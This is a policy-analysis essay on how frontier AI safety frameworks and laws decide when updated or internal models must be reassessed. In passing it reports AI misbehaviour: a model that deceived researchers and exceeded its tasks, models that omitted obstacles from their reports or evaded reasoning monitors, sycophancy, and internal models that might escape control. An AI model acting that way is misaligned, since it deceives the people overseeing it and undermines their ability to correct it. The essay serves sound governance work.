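A second trigger is meant to cover the period between reports. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The comparison concerns the risks from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, and automated research. The analysis need only explain how the new model changes earlier conclusions. For example, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on how the model affects the latest Risk Report's analysis of autonomy.

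Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the policy gives no number or benchmark. The basis for comparison is clearer than in SB 53, because Anthropic must compare each new version with those it has already analysed. Small weekly updates would therefore add up if Anthropic published no analysis of them. However, an analysis in a system card also counts, so if every small update came with a card that briefly discussed these risks, the baseline would reset each time. That is less worrying than silent updates, because each version would get some published analysis, but the policy sets no minimum for how careful that analysis must be.

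"All models" includes unreleased models that Anthropic has analysed in a Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic publishes an analysis of a powerful in-house model and six weeks later releases a slightly weaker model that is still far more capable than any the public has had. Read literally, the policy requires no off-cycle analysis of the released model, because it isn't more capable than the in-house one. Yet public release creates a risk of misuse that in-house use mostly doesn't. The next Risk Report would have to cover the released model, but that might be months later.

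For public releases, the trigger also depends only on capability. Weakening a model's refusals or changing its tendencies could make a version more dangerous without making it more capable, and its release alone wouldn't then require an off-cycle analysis. Models that Anthropic deploys internally have a separate trigger based on risk. If the company finds that such a model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, an analysis is due within 30 days. Under a different rule for safeguards, Anthropic must either keep to the practices described in its latest Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It must also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

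The policy has no separate rule for new tools. Giving Heron 1.1 a command line would trigger an analysis only if the developer decided that this made the model significantly more capable, or significantly riskier in its in-house use. The policy also sets no trigger for versions that other people make. It treats stolen or modified weights as a danger to consider in the safety argument for the original model, which is sensible because Anthropic can't test versions it has never seen.

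The RSP's list of capability thresholds does not include cyberattacks, so a large improvement in hacking alone might trigger few requirements under the policy. Anthropic tests for hacking ability anyway. In its assessment of the point updates Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It also reassessed biological, research and alignment risks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's usual practice can therefore go further than the RSP requires, but the company could change that practice without amending the policy.

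### Anthropic's reasons and the critics

Anthropic says it takes the more flexible approach because it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It has also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it prefers to ask what argument a developer would have to make about the risk. It introduced the coverage date because it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards, and staff would otherwise have to incorporate last-minute changes.

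Before the 2026 rewrite, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic's main argument for the change is that pausing while less careful companies continued could be less safe overall. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. This argument may justify changing the conditions for pausing, but it doesn't explain why a company would need to stop using the amount of compute or the number of months elapsed to decide what to test.

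In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility "creates a challenge" because developers may disagree about what good risk assessment involves.

There is a case for the new system even on the narrow question of which versions get assessed, because Risk Reports cover every public model and readers can see the unredacted reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, notes that the reports also let Anthropic signal that the risk from the industry is unacceptably high, even if the company carries on. The public learns much less from a precise internal schedule if the company keeps the results to itself.

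Outside checks on these judgements are limited, though. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but the check doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that a report came out on time, but would find it harder to challenge Anthropic's view that a new model wasn't significantly more capable.

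### OpenAI's two frameworks

The OpenAI governance framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, if they meet either California's definition of a frontier model or the EU's definition of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A distilled model like Heron Mini, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would therefore probably be outside it, unless the EU treated the model as a version of its parent. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it could still apply to such a model.

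Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on each model within the framework's scope. These measure proxies for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a higher risk tier. A low score can help rule that out. If a model scores high, OpenAI considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model and more expensive outside tests, because the score alone doesn't prove that the model has reached the tier. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI relies more on monitoring after release because it thinks evaluations before deployment are less useful for that risk.

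Two features of this process help with later updates. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may get the model to do, since better tools and prompting can bring out more. Its top tier for cyberattacks also refers to a "tool-augmented model". If OpenAI tests a model with good tools before release, adding similar tools to the product later is less likely to reveal unexpected capabilities. The framework also allows for a safety margin but gives no figure. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had done so.

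After release, the framework has three ways for a new version to get more attention.

The first follows the rule on updating Model Reports in the EU's code of practice. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting a model's risks, it will reassess those risks and update the report "as appropriate". The framework's examples include further post-training and new integrations into OpenAI's systems, so Heron 1.1 could qualify because of its extra reinforcement learning or its command line. The framework applies this rule only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

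The second is a review every six months of whether to update the reports on OpenAI's most capable models. The three grounds for skipping an update come from the Code, and two are nearly unchanged: OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The remaining ground, that the model hasn't changed since the last update, is looser than in the Code because OpenAI's version adds "materially" and mentions only capabilities, not tendencies or affordances. Giving Heron 1.1 a command line, which is an affordance, would rule out the Code's exception, but under OpenAI's wording the developer could argue that the model's own capabilities hadn't changed. OpenAI has signed the Code and must follow it regardless. Its framework is only a summary, so the fuller text it gives the Commission may be stricter, but the public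 version is the one California can enforce.

The third is what OpenAI calls light-touch evaluations, which are quicker than a full assessment and help it decide whether a version needs more safeguards or an updated report. OpenAI "may from time to time" run these at suitable trigger points, which "may include" the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The release of an updated model would be a good trigger, since anyone can see when it happens and the tests take few resources. But because the wording makes these tests optional, OpenAI could release ten updates without running any of them and still comply with that passage.

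OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework out of date because most of it dated from December 2023. OpenAI kept using it in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier concluded only that Astra might meet the threshold, but changed its view after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations.

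Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was working on a framework to put this into practice. If OpenAI adopts such a rule, continued training could trigger a safety review long before anyone decides to release the model.

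### Tests for "substantially modified"

SB 53 leaves it to each large frontier developer to explain in its framework when a model counts as "substantially modified", but OpenAI's governance framework has no explicit test for this.

OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly establish when an update to a model requires a new transparency report in California. It treats the EU's Model Reports and California's transparency reports as the same document, so the grounds for updating a Model Report might also be the grounds for publishing a new transparency report. This would be a sensible test, and it would cover changes to tools as well as weights, but the passage containing those grounds applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. The light-touch evaluations aren't limited to those models, but they are optional, and the framework doesn't explain what result would make a modification substantial.

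Anthropic's RSP has no such test either, because Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents. The test would belong in its Frontier Compliance Framework. When it announced that framework, Anthropic described a tiered system for evaluating cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as sabotage and loss of control, but didn't explain how it identifies a substantial modification. It used similar wording in its proposal for a federal law, under which companies would update system cards "if models are substantially modified".

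The RSP's phrase "significantly more capable" would be a poor test of whether a model has been substantially modified. Removing a model's refusals substantially modifies it in any ordinary sense, but may not make it more capable. The phrase also compares a model with all the others that Anthropic has analysed, so a heavily modified small model would not qualify if Anthropic had already analysed a stronger one.

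A useful test would name the version used for comparison and list some changes that always require a report, such as removing a safeguard or giving the model a new kind of access to other systems. For new weights, it could require a report when either the added training compute or the score on a stated benchmark passes a set threshold. The company would still need discretion over unanticipated changes, but outsiders could tell when it had broken its own rule in ordinary cases.

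### Measurable triggers and judgement

Like other compute thresholds, Anthropic's old trigger missed improvements that needed little compute, and a company could avoid it by stopping just below the threshold. A judgement about capability and risk can take such improvements into account, and it doesn't require the company to spend weeks testing a version that used more compute but is no more dangerous.

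However, someone has to test Heron 1.1 to know whether it is significantly more capable than Heron. If the developer decides from a general impression that the update is minor, it may never run the test that would have shown otherwise. Staff also have an incentive to call the update minor, because a significant change means more work and perhaps a later release.

Outsiders can check fixed time limits most easily. They would know if Anthropic went seven months without a Risk Report. The three-day delay in 2024 was trivial, but it counted as a breach because the policy set a numerical time limit, and Anthropic disclosed it. Breaches are harder to identify when an assessment is required only once the developer decides that a model is significantly more capable, because that decision has no deadline.

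The old compute trigger was hard to check because companies often keep their training compute secret, and effective compute also depends on an estimate of how much training methods have improved. Two honest researchers at the same company could disagree about whether a new model had reached 3.5 or 4.5 times the effective compute of the last one. The trigger limited the company's discretion, but it did not let outsiders see the result.

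When a company relies on judgement, outsiders can still run their own benchmarks on the old and new versions, at least for public releases, and ask why the company considered the difference insignificant. This works fairly well for coding or mathematics but badly for biological weapons, because safeguards block the relevant questions and only the developer can easily switch them off.

The two kinds of trigger work better together. Anthropic's policy from 2024 to early 2026 came close to combining them. It provided for preliminary assessments of whether a model was notably more capable, and the six-month limit could catch what the compute trigger missed. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, could also choose to call for a comprehensive assessment. The current policy relies on a calendar and on judgement, and lacks an automatic check on each update. OpenAI's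 framework already describes such a check, a quick evaluation whenever it releases an updated model. Changing "may" to "will" in that passage would probably do more to catch dangerous updates than a new compute threshold. The results would then inform the decision about whether a full assessment was necessary.

A fixed reference model would also help, because the threshold wouldn't rise with every release. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires close monitoring of reinforcement learning for every model "at Sol capability and above", where Sol is another OpenAI model. Anthropic's earlier promise about models exceeding Opus 4.5 also used a fixed reference. People can still argue about whether a version has reached the reference model's level.

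### The current frameworks compared

The table applies Anthropic's RSP 3.4 and OpenAI's governance framework to the kinds of version in the Heron example. Each company also has another framework that may require more.

| | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones | Models above the legal thresholds that OpenAI deploys externally, and some internal uses |
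| Regular review | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models |
| Trigger between reviews | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risks is materially undermined (EU models only) |
| Saved checkpoint that nobody uses | Outside the scope | Outside the scope, though risk assessment may take place during development |
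| Point update, such as Heron 1.1 | In the next Risk Report; sooner if significantly more capable | Optional light-touch evaluation; new assessment if the change materially undermines the earlier one |
| Small distilled model, such as Heron Mini | Covered if public, perhaps as part of a group | Probably outside if below the legal thresholds |
| New tools | No separate trigger | Can trigger a new assessment if they materially increase risk |
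| Weaker safeguards | Reported if noteworthy, usually in the next Risk Report | Can trigger a new assessment if they materially undermine the earlier one |
| Versions made by outsiders | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |
| Relief for similar models | Joint analysis, with a justification | No six-monthly update if "similarly safe or safer" |
| Test for "substantially modified" | None; left to the Frontier Compliance Framework | No express test |

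## Differences between the version tested and the version released

A developer can follow its safety framework and still release weights that have not gone through the slowest tests. Those tests take weeks, and the model usually keeps changing while they run. The developer then releases a later checkpoint and argues that the earlier results still apply to it.

### Why testing falls behind

About two months before Heron's launch, its developer picks a promising checkpoint from post-training and sends it to outside evaluators, who need about four weeks to test it. That is roughly the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests. Meanwhile, the engineers continue reinforcement learning, because stopping would leave expensive chips idle, and fix faults such as Heron refusing harmless medical questions. By the time the evaluators report, the release candidate has had about four more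 weeks of training than the checkpoint they tested.

The evaluators' findings can make the released version differ more from the one they tested. If they discover a way past Heron's refusals, the developer will train the model to resist it, which produces a new version. A developer that retested everything after each repair might never finish. It could freeze the weights for the last month before release, but then it would have to either leave any fault the tests revealed or fix it and start the month again.

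Some differences are deliberate. Testers measuring how much a model could help an attacker often use a version with weakened refusals, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. The released product also has its own instructions, filters and reasoning limit, which may not match the testers' setup.

Faster training makes it harder for testers to keep up with new versions. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, OpenAI already had GPT-6.1 days after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and could largely train such a model within a week. If so, it could train four successors during a four-week evaluation.

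### When earlier results carry over

To rely on an earlier checkpoint's results, a developer has to show that the released version is still below the capability threshold:

tested score + testing error + later gain < threshold

The testing error includes any capability the testers failed to bring out. Suppose the threshold on a hacking test is 60, the tested checkpoint scored 45, and the error could be 5 points. Later training can then add almost 10 points before the model could reach the threshold. If quick tests show Heron gaining 2 points a week, the results should hold for four weeks of further training but not for five.

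The best evidence comes from repeating some of the tests on the release candidate, although a small repeat can be misleading. If the tested checkpoint solved 20 of 100 tasks and the release candidate solved 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would run from about 7 points worse to 15 points better, treating the attempts as independent. The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even if the model had improved a lot. With 1,000 tasks each and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 0 to 8 points better. The developer should decide before the repeat how large a difference would require a full evaluation, because it will be tempting afterwards to call any difference small.

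The purpose of the extra training also matters, since a week of work on tone is less worrying than a week of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. But training can have unintended effects, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates. OpenAI measured how well the model could control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, when told to. This matters because monitoring systems read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

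Unlike in previous models, this ability grew especially during reinforcement learning. A test on a checkpoint from early in that run would therefore probably have given a reassuring result that no longer held by the end. OpenAI was still investigating why the ability grew, and was fairly confident that it hadn't significantly rewarded the model for what its reasoning looked like.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini

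OpenAI released o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length, on 5 December 2024. The version of the *o1 System Card* (2024) published that day states that OpenAI's evaluations applied to "the full family of o1 models" and that the production model's scores might vary slightly. Government institutes in the US and UK had tested "a version" of o1 before release.

In a later version of the card, OpenAI named two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on the near-final checkpoint, and external red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, also worked with it. The released version went through the more routine safety tests. OpenAI described the changes between the two as incremental post-training that made the model better at following formats and instructions. It determined that the earlier "frontier testing" still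 applied because the base model was the same.

An unchanged base model is weak evidence that two checkpoints of a model like o1 are equally capable, because o1's reasoning ability came largely from post-training. Better format and instruction following can also raise scores on dangerous-capability tests. A model using a command line has to write each command correctly, and it may fail a long task if it forgets one instruction. OpenAI's two checkpoints may well have been almost equally capable, but the company stated its conclusion without figures that would let a reader check it.

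The blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* argued that the card's test results largely came from models other than the released one. It also objected that o1 scored implausibly low on many of the dangerous-capability tests, even for a weaker checkpoint. The second objection is more serious, because if testers underestimated the near-final checkpoint, their results would understate the released model's capabilities even if the two models were identical.

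In April 2025, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that releasing a model different from the one evaluated was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it launched.

OpenAI ran more of its evaluations on the final version of its next reasoning model, o3-mini, released in January 2025. According to the *o3-mini System Card*, only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, which again differed from the released version by "small incremental" post-training on the same base model. This split is reasonable because automated tests are easy to repeat, while tests that depend on people are slow.

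For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic tested several snapshots during training and based its conclusions on the release candidates and the trend across snapshots. A trend is more useful than one early result because it indicates how quickly a capability is growing.

A tested checkpoint can also be worse than the released one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that it advised against deploying that snapshot. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 and reported that further training had largely fixed the underlying problem. That may have been right, but Apollo's published warning was about the unreleased snapshot, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests of the released version.

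### Missing and late documents

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get a separate card because it wasn't a frontier model. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI published some safety results and said the model added no new ways of interacting and wasn't more intelligent than o3, which had its own card. This reasoning resembles the EU code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, and it's a sensible reason to do less testing. But outsiders can't judge the comparison without the scores, which is a reason to publish at least a short document at launch.

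Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. The company said it had tested the model for safety, but that the release was experimental and a card would follow when the model became generally available. The public was already using the model, so the experimental label did little to reduce the risk. Under California's later SB 53, a developer might still argue that such a release was primarily for evaluation and therefore wasn't deployment.

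A system card sometimes covers only part of a release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, and the blog post about o1 had raised the same problem with that model's "pro" version. Pro versions typically use more computing power on each answer, so results for the standard version may understate their risk.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

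OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. It hadn't announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle.

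Nothing suggests that the update made GPT-4o better at hacking or biology, so a rule covering only dangerous capabilities could reasonably have allowed it. But OpenAI misjudged the size of the change despite having trial data and expert testers. This is a harder problem because most current rules rely on the developer to make a similar judgement about whether an update is "material", "substantial" or "significant".

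### The GPT-6 series

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and kept adding to the series over the next eleven weeks. The documents varied a lot.

| Date (2026) | Version | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | System card |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to the Astra card |
| 29 September | "Dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra | Appendix to the Astra card |
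| 7 October | Updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Separate card |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the Astra card |
| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6, for life sciences | Addendum |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | New system card |

OpenAI had used short updates before. In December 2025 it documented GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which described its safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. An addendum can be enough if it covers what changed. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a new set of biological and chemical tests, the obvious ones to repeat for a model specialised in biology, and sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The dots are a system update, so their appendix is also evidence that a developer can document a new product built on an existing model.

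GPT-6.1 Astra is missing from the table because OpenAI didn't release it. On 28 September the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that it fell short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer intends. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

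Capability ratings alone might not have stopped the release of GPT-6 Astra's successor. Astra had already reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's framework, so its successor couldn't be rated any higher in that category. The tests that mattered measured what the successor tended to do with its abilities.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions, so a developer using the model without those instructions would presumably see more.

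In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes other differences he found in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). He writes that OpenAI saw both models become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

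These last findings make the similar alignment scores harder to interpret. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, the same score is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one release, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra's scores should make some allowance for the new model's greater awareness of being tested.

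GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released externally that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, which had the same version number and launch date, did not meet it. If a rule had treated "GPT-6.2" as one model and required testing only Sol, the tests would have missed that Astra met the threshold.

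If a rule had exempted point releases, OpenAI could have launched GPT-6.1 Astra without running the tests that stopped the launch. GPT-6.2 Astra could have crossed the self-improvement threshold with no published assessment, and users might not have learned about the omitted obstacles or the weaker jailbreak resistance. OpenAI would probably have run many of these tests anyway, since it has its own reasons not to sell a deceptive model. But it would have been free to skip them when a deadline was close, or to keep the results to itself.

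Some of the retesting changed little, with scores on the tests for "High" biological capability falling slightly and both models still rated "High". Carrying over GPT-6 Astra's results would have led to the same rating, but nobody could have been sure of that without retesting. This uncertainty is a reason to run OpenAI's optional light-touch evaluations on every point release.

### What outsiders can verify

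Outsiders can learn little from a version number about how much a model has changed. Roboflow's *GPT-5.6 Terra vs GPT-6 Astra* explains that since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has combined a generation number with a name for the capability tier, such as Sol or Terra, and updates each tier on its own schedule. Despite the small change in version number, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a science benchmark at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The lower cost also means an attacker can afford more attempts at misuse.

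A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a card for an October update to two models that kept their names. Without the card, users might have noticed that the answers were different but couldn't have told whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the hidden instructions or a filter.

Model names can be confusing even when documentation exists. Newsroom America lists prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI was selling a model under that name before GPT-6.2 arrived, but readers can't tell from the names alone how that model relates to the updated GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which has a different version number and tier name from GPT-6 Astra.

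Dated names are more useful because a researcher can repeat an experiment months later and expect the same model. For example, OpenAI has sold versions of GPT-4o to software developers under names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", alongside a general name that it can switch to a newer version. But this depends on the company keeping the dated version available and unchanged, and people using an ordinary chatbot usually can't choose a dated version.

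Comparing two system cards doesn't solve the problem either. When OpenAI compares a new model with an older one, it may use the latest version of the older model, whose scores can differ from those published when the older model launched. The tests can also change. Less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's new scores to an appendix. It also corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. The card's change log records these revisions.

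Outsiders can look for unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same prompts every week, but they would need about 430 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% at the 5% significance level. If the prompts are about biological weapons, the company may also block the account that sends them.

A developer could prove that it had released the same weights it tested by publishing a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. Anyone could check the hash of an open-weight model, but checking a closed model would require access to the company's servers. A mismatch would show only that the weights had changed, and the hash wouldn't cover tools or instructions.

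Evaluators who work inside a company are in a much better position to check whether the released version matches the one tested. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within an agreed scope, so it may be able to compare the tested and released versions only if OpenAI has agreed to that.

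## Models used only inside the company

A company's own evaluators can also examine models that outsiders never use. Suppose Heron's developer trains a successor, Osprey, in a new pre-training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. On 1 March its staff start using Osprey to write code and run experiments, and the company has no plan to release it. A rule that requires an assessment only before release would not cover Osprey, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

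### Dangers before release

Keeping a model in-house mostly removes the risk that a customer will misuse it, but the model could still act against its developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal deployment, often long before release. A misaligned model might start running somewhere in the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the summer's hack of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

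Someone could also steal Osprey's weights. The thief could do as much with Osprey as with a released model, and could train away its refusals. Employees are a risk too, partly because a company's internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its products.

The third danger is speed, because a strong internal model can help build a stronger one before anyone outside the company knows that either exists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate of how much this was happening at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

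### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must follow its framework, so Osprey's developer would break the law if it skipped an internal review it had promised in its framework.

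The Act doesn't define "extensively". Ten engineers trying Osprey for a week probably wouldn't count, and half the company relying on it every day probably would.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the Office in writing. If Osprey's developer last reported at the end of February, the next summary would be due at the end of May, after staff had used the model for three months. The summary only has to cover assessments the developer has already done, so if it first assesses Osprey in June, it can leave Osprey out of the May summary.

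A summary could also leave out a model's effect on AI research. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by three kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user. Doubling the speed of AI development isn't one of them, although it could make all three possible sooner.

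The Office must restrict these summaries to staff who specifically need them, and the California Public Records Act doesn't apply to them. The rules for safety incident reports are less strict. The Office must review those reports, may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, and will publish anonymised information about them every year from 2027. None of these provisions covers the internal-use summaries, so an official who read that Osprey had crossed a capability threshold would have no stated duty to act.

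The state might learn more, but only after an incident. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

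The public learns much less, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to third parties. Its developer would never have to publish one for Osprey. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less doesn't have to write a framework or send summaries. Such a developer could use a model like Osprey for years without assessing it, as long as nothing happened that it had to report.

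### The EU AI Act

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's duties for providers apply to Osprey. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and it defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Read literally, Osprey isn't a general-purpose model and has no provider. But the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start at pre-training, before the model reaches the market.

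The European Commission expects companies to notify it before the large pre-training run if a model's planned compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and to assess risks continuously once the run starts. These expectations make sense for a model headed to market, because launch is too late to start managing risks from training. They are harder to apply to a company that honestly intends to keep its model in-house, and that intention is hard to verify and could easily change.

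If Osprey came from Heron's pre-training run, however, the lifecycle rule would treat the two as the same model. Because Heron is already on the market, the duty of continuous assessment would then cover Osprey too. The EU rules therefore cover an unreleased update more clearly than an unreleased new model, even though the new model is more likely to bring a large jump in capability.

Internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The Commission's examples include in-house use that a company depends on to supply its customers or that affects people's rights in the EU. If Heron's chatbot relied on Osprey to check every answer, Osprey would probably qualify. Using Osprey to develop next year's model is a weaker case, because the product doesn't exist yet. Recital 97 of the Act supports the argument for coverage by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to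 the relevant duties, but a recital can only guide how a court reads the Act.

The research exclusion is also ambiguous. It presumably refers to prototypes that researchers are studying, but a company could try to apply it to a model that does the research itself. That would exempt the use that most worries Apollo and METR, so the Commission should rule out that reading.

The Code of Practice requires lighter evaluations before a model's launch, at trigger points that the company chooses. It also requires a signatory to find the risks acceptable before it proceeds with developing or using a model, not only before releasing one. But the Code sets no date for a full assessment of a model that never reaches the market.

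### What the company frameworks cover

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has the most detailed conditions for assessing these models. A Risk Report must cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those from models in an earlier Risk Report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

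This minimum is useful because a company should know whether it has set a model to do research without people. But if a scientist approved Osprey's plans each morning and Osprey did everything else, the developer could argue that the research wasn't "fully" autonomous.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic has 30 days to analyse a riskier internal model, starting from the day it determines that the model is riskier. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If Osprey's developer followed the same rule and made its determination on 20 May, the analysis would be due by 19 June, 110 days after staff started using the model. With development at twice its earlier speed, the company could make as much progress in those 110 days as it previously made in about seven months.

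A deadline counted from the first day of extensive use would be much easier to check. The company would have to write up some models that turned out to be unremarkable, but a short note on each would be enough.

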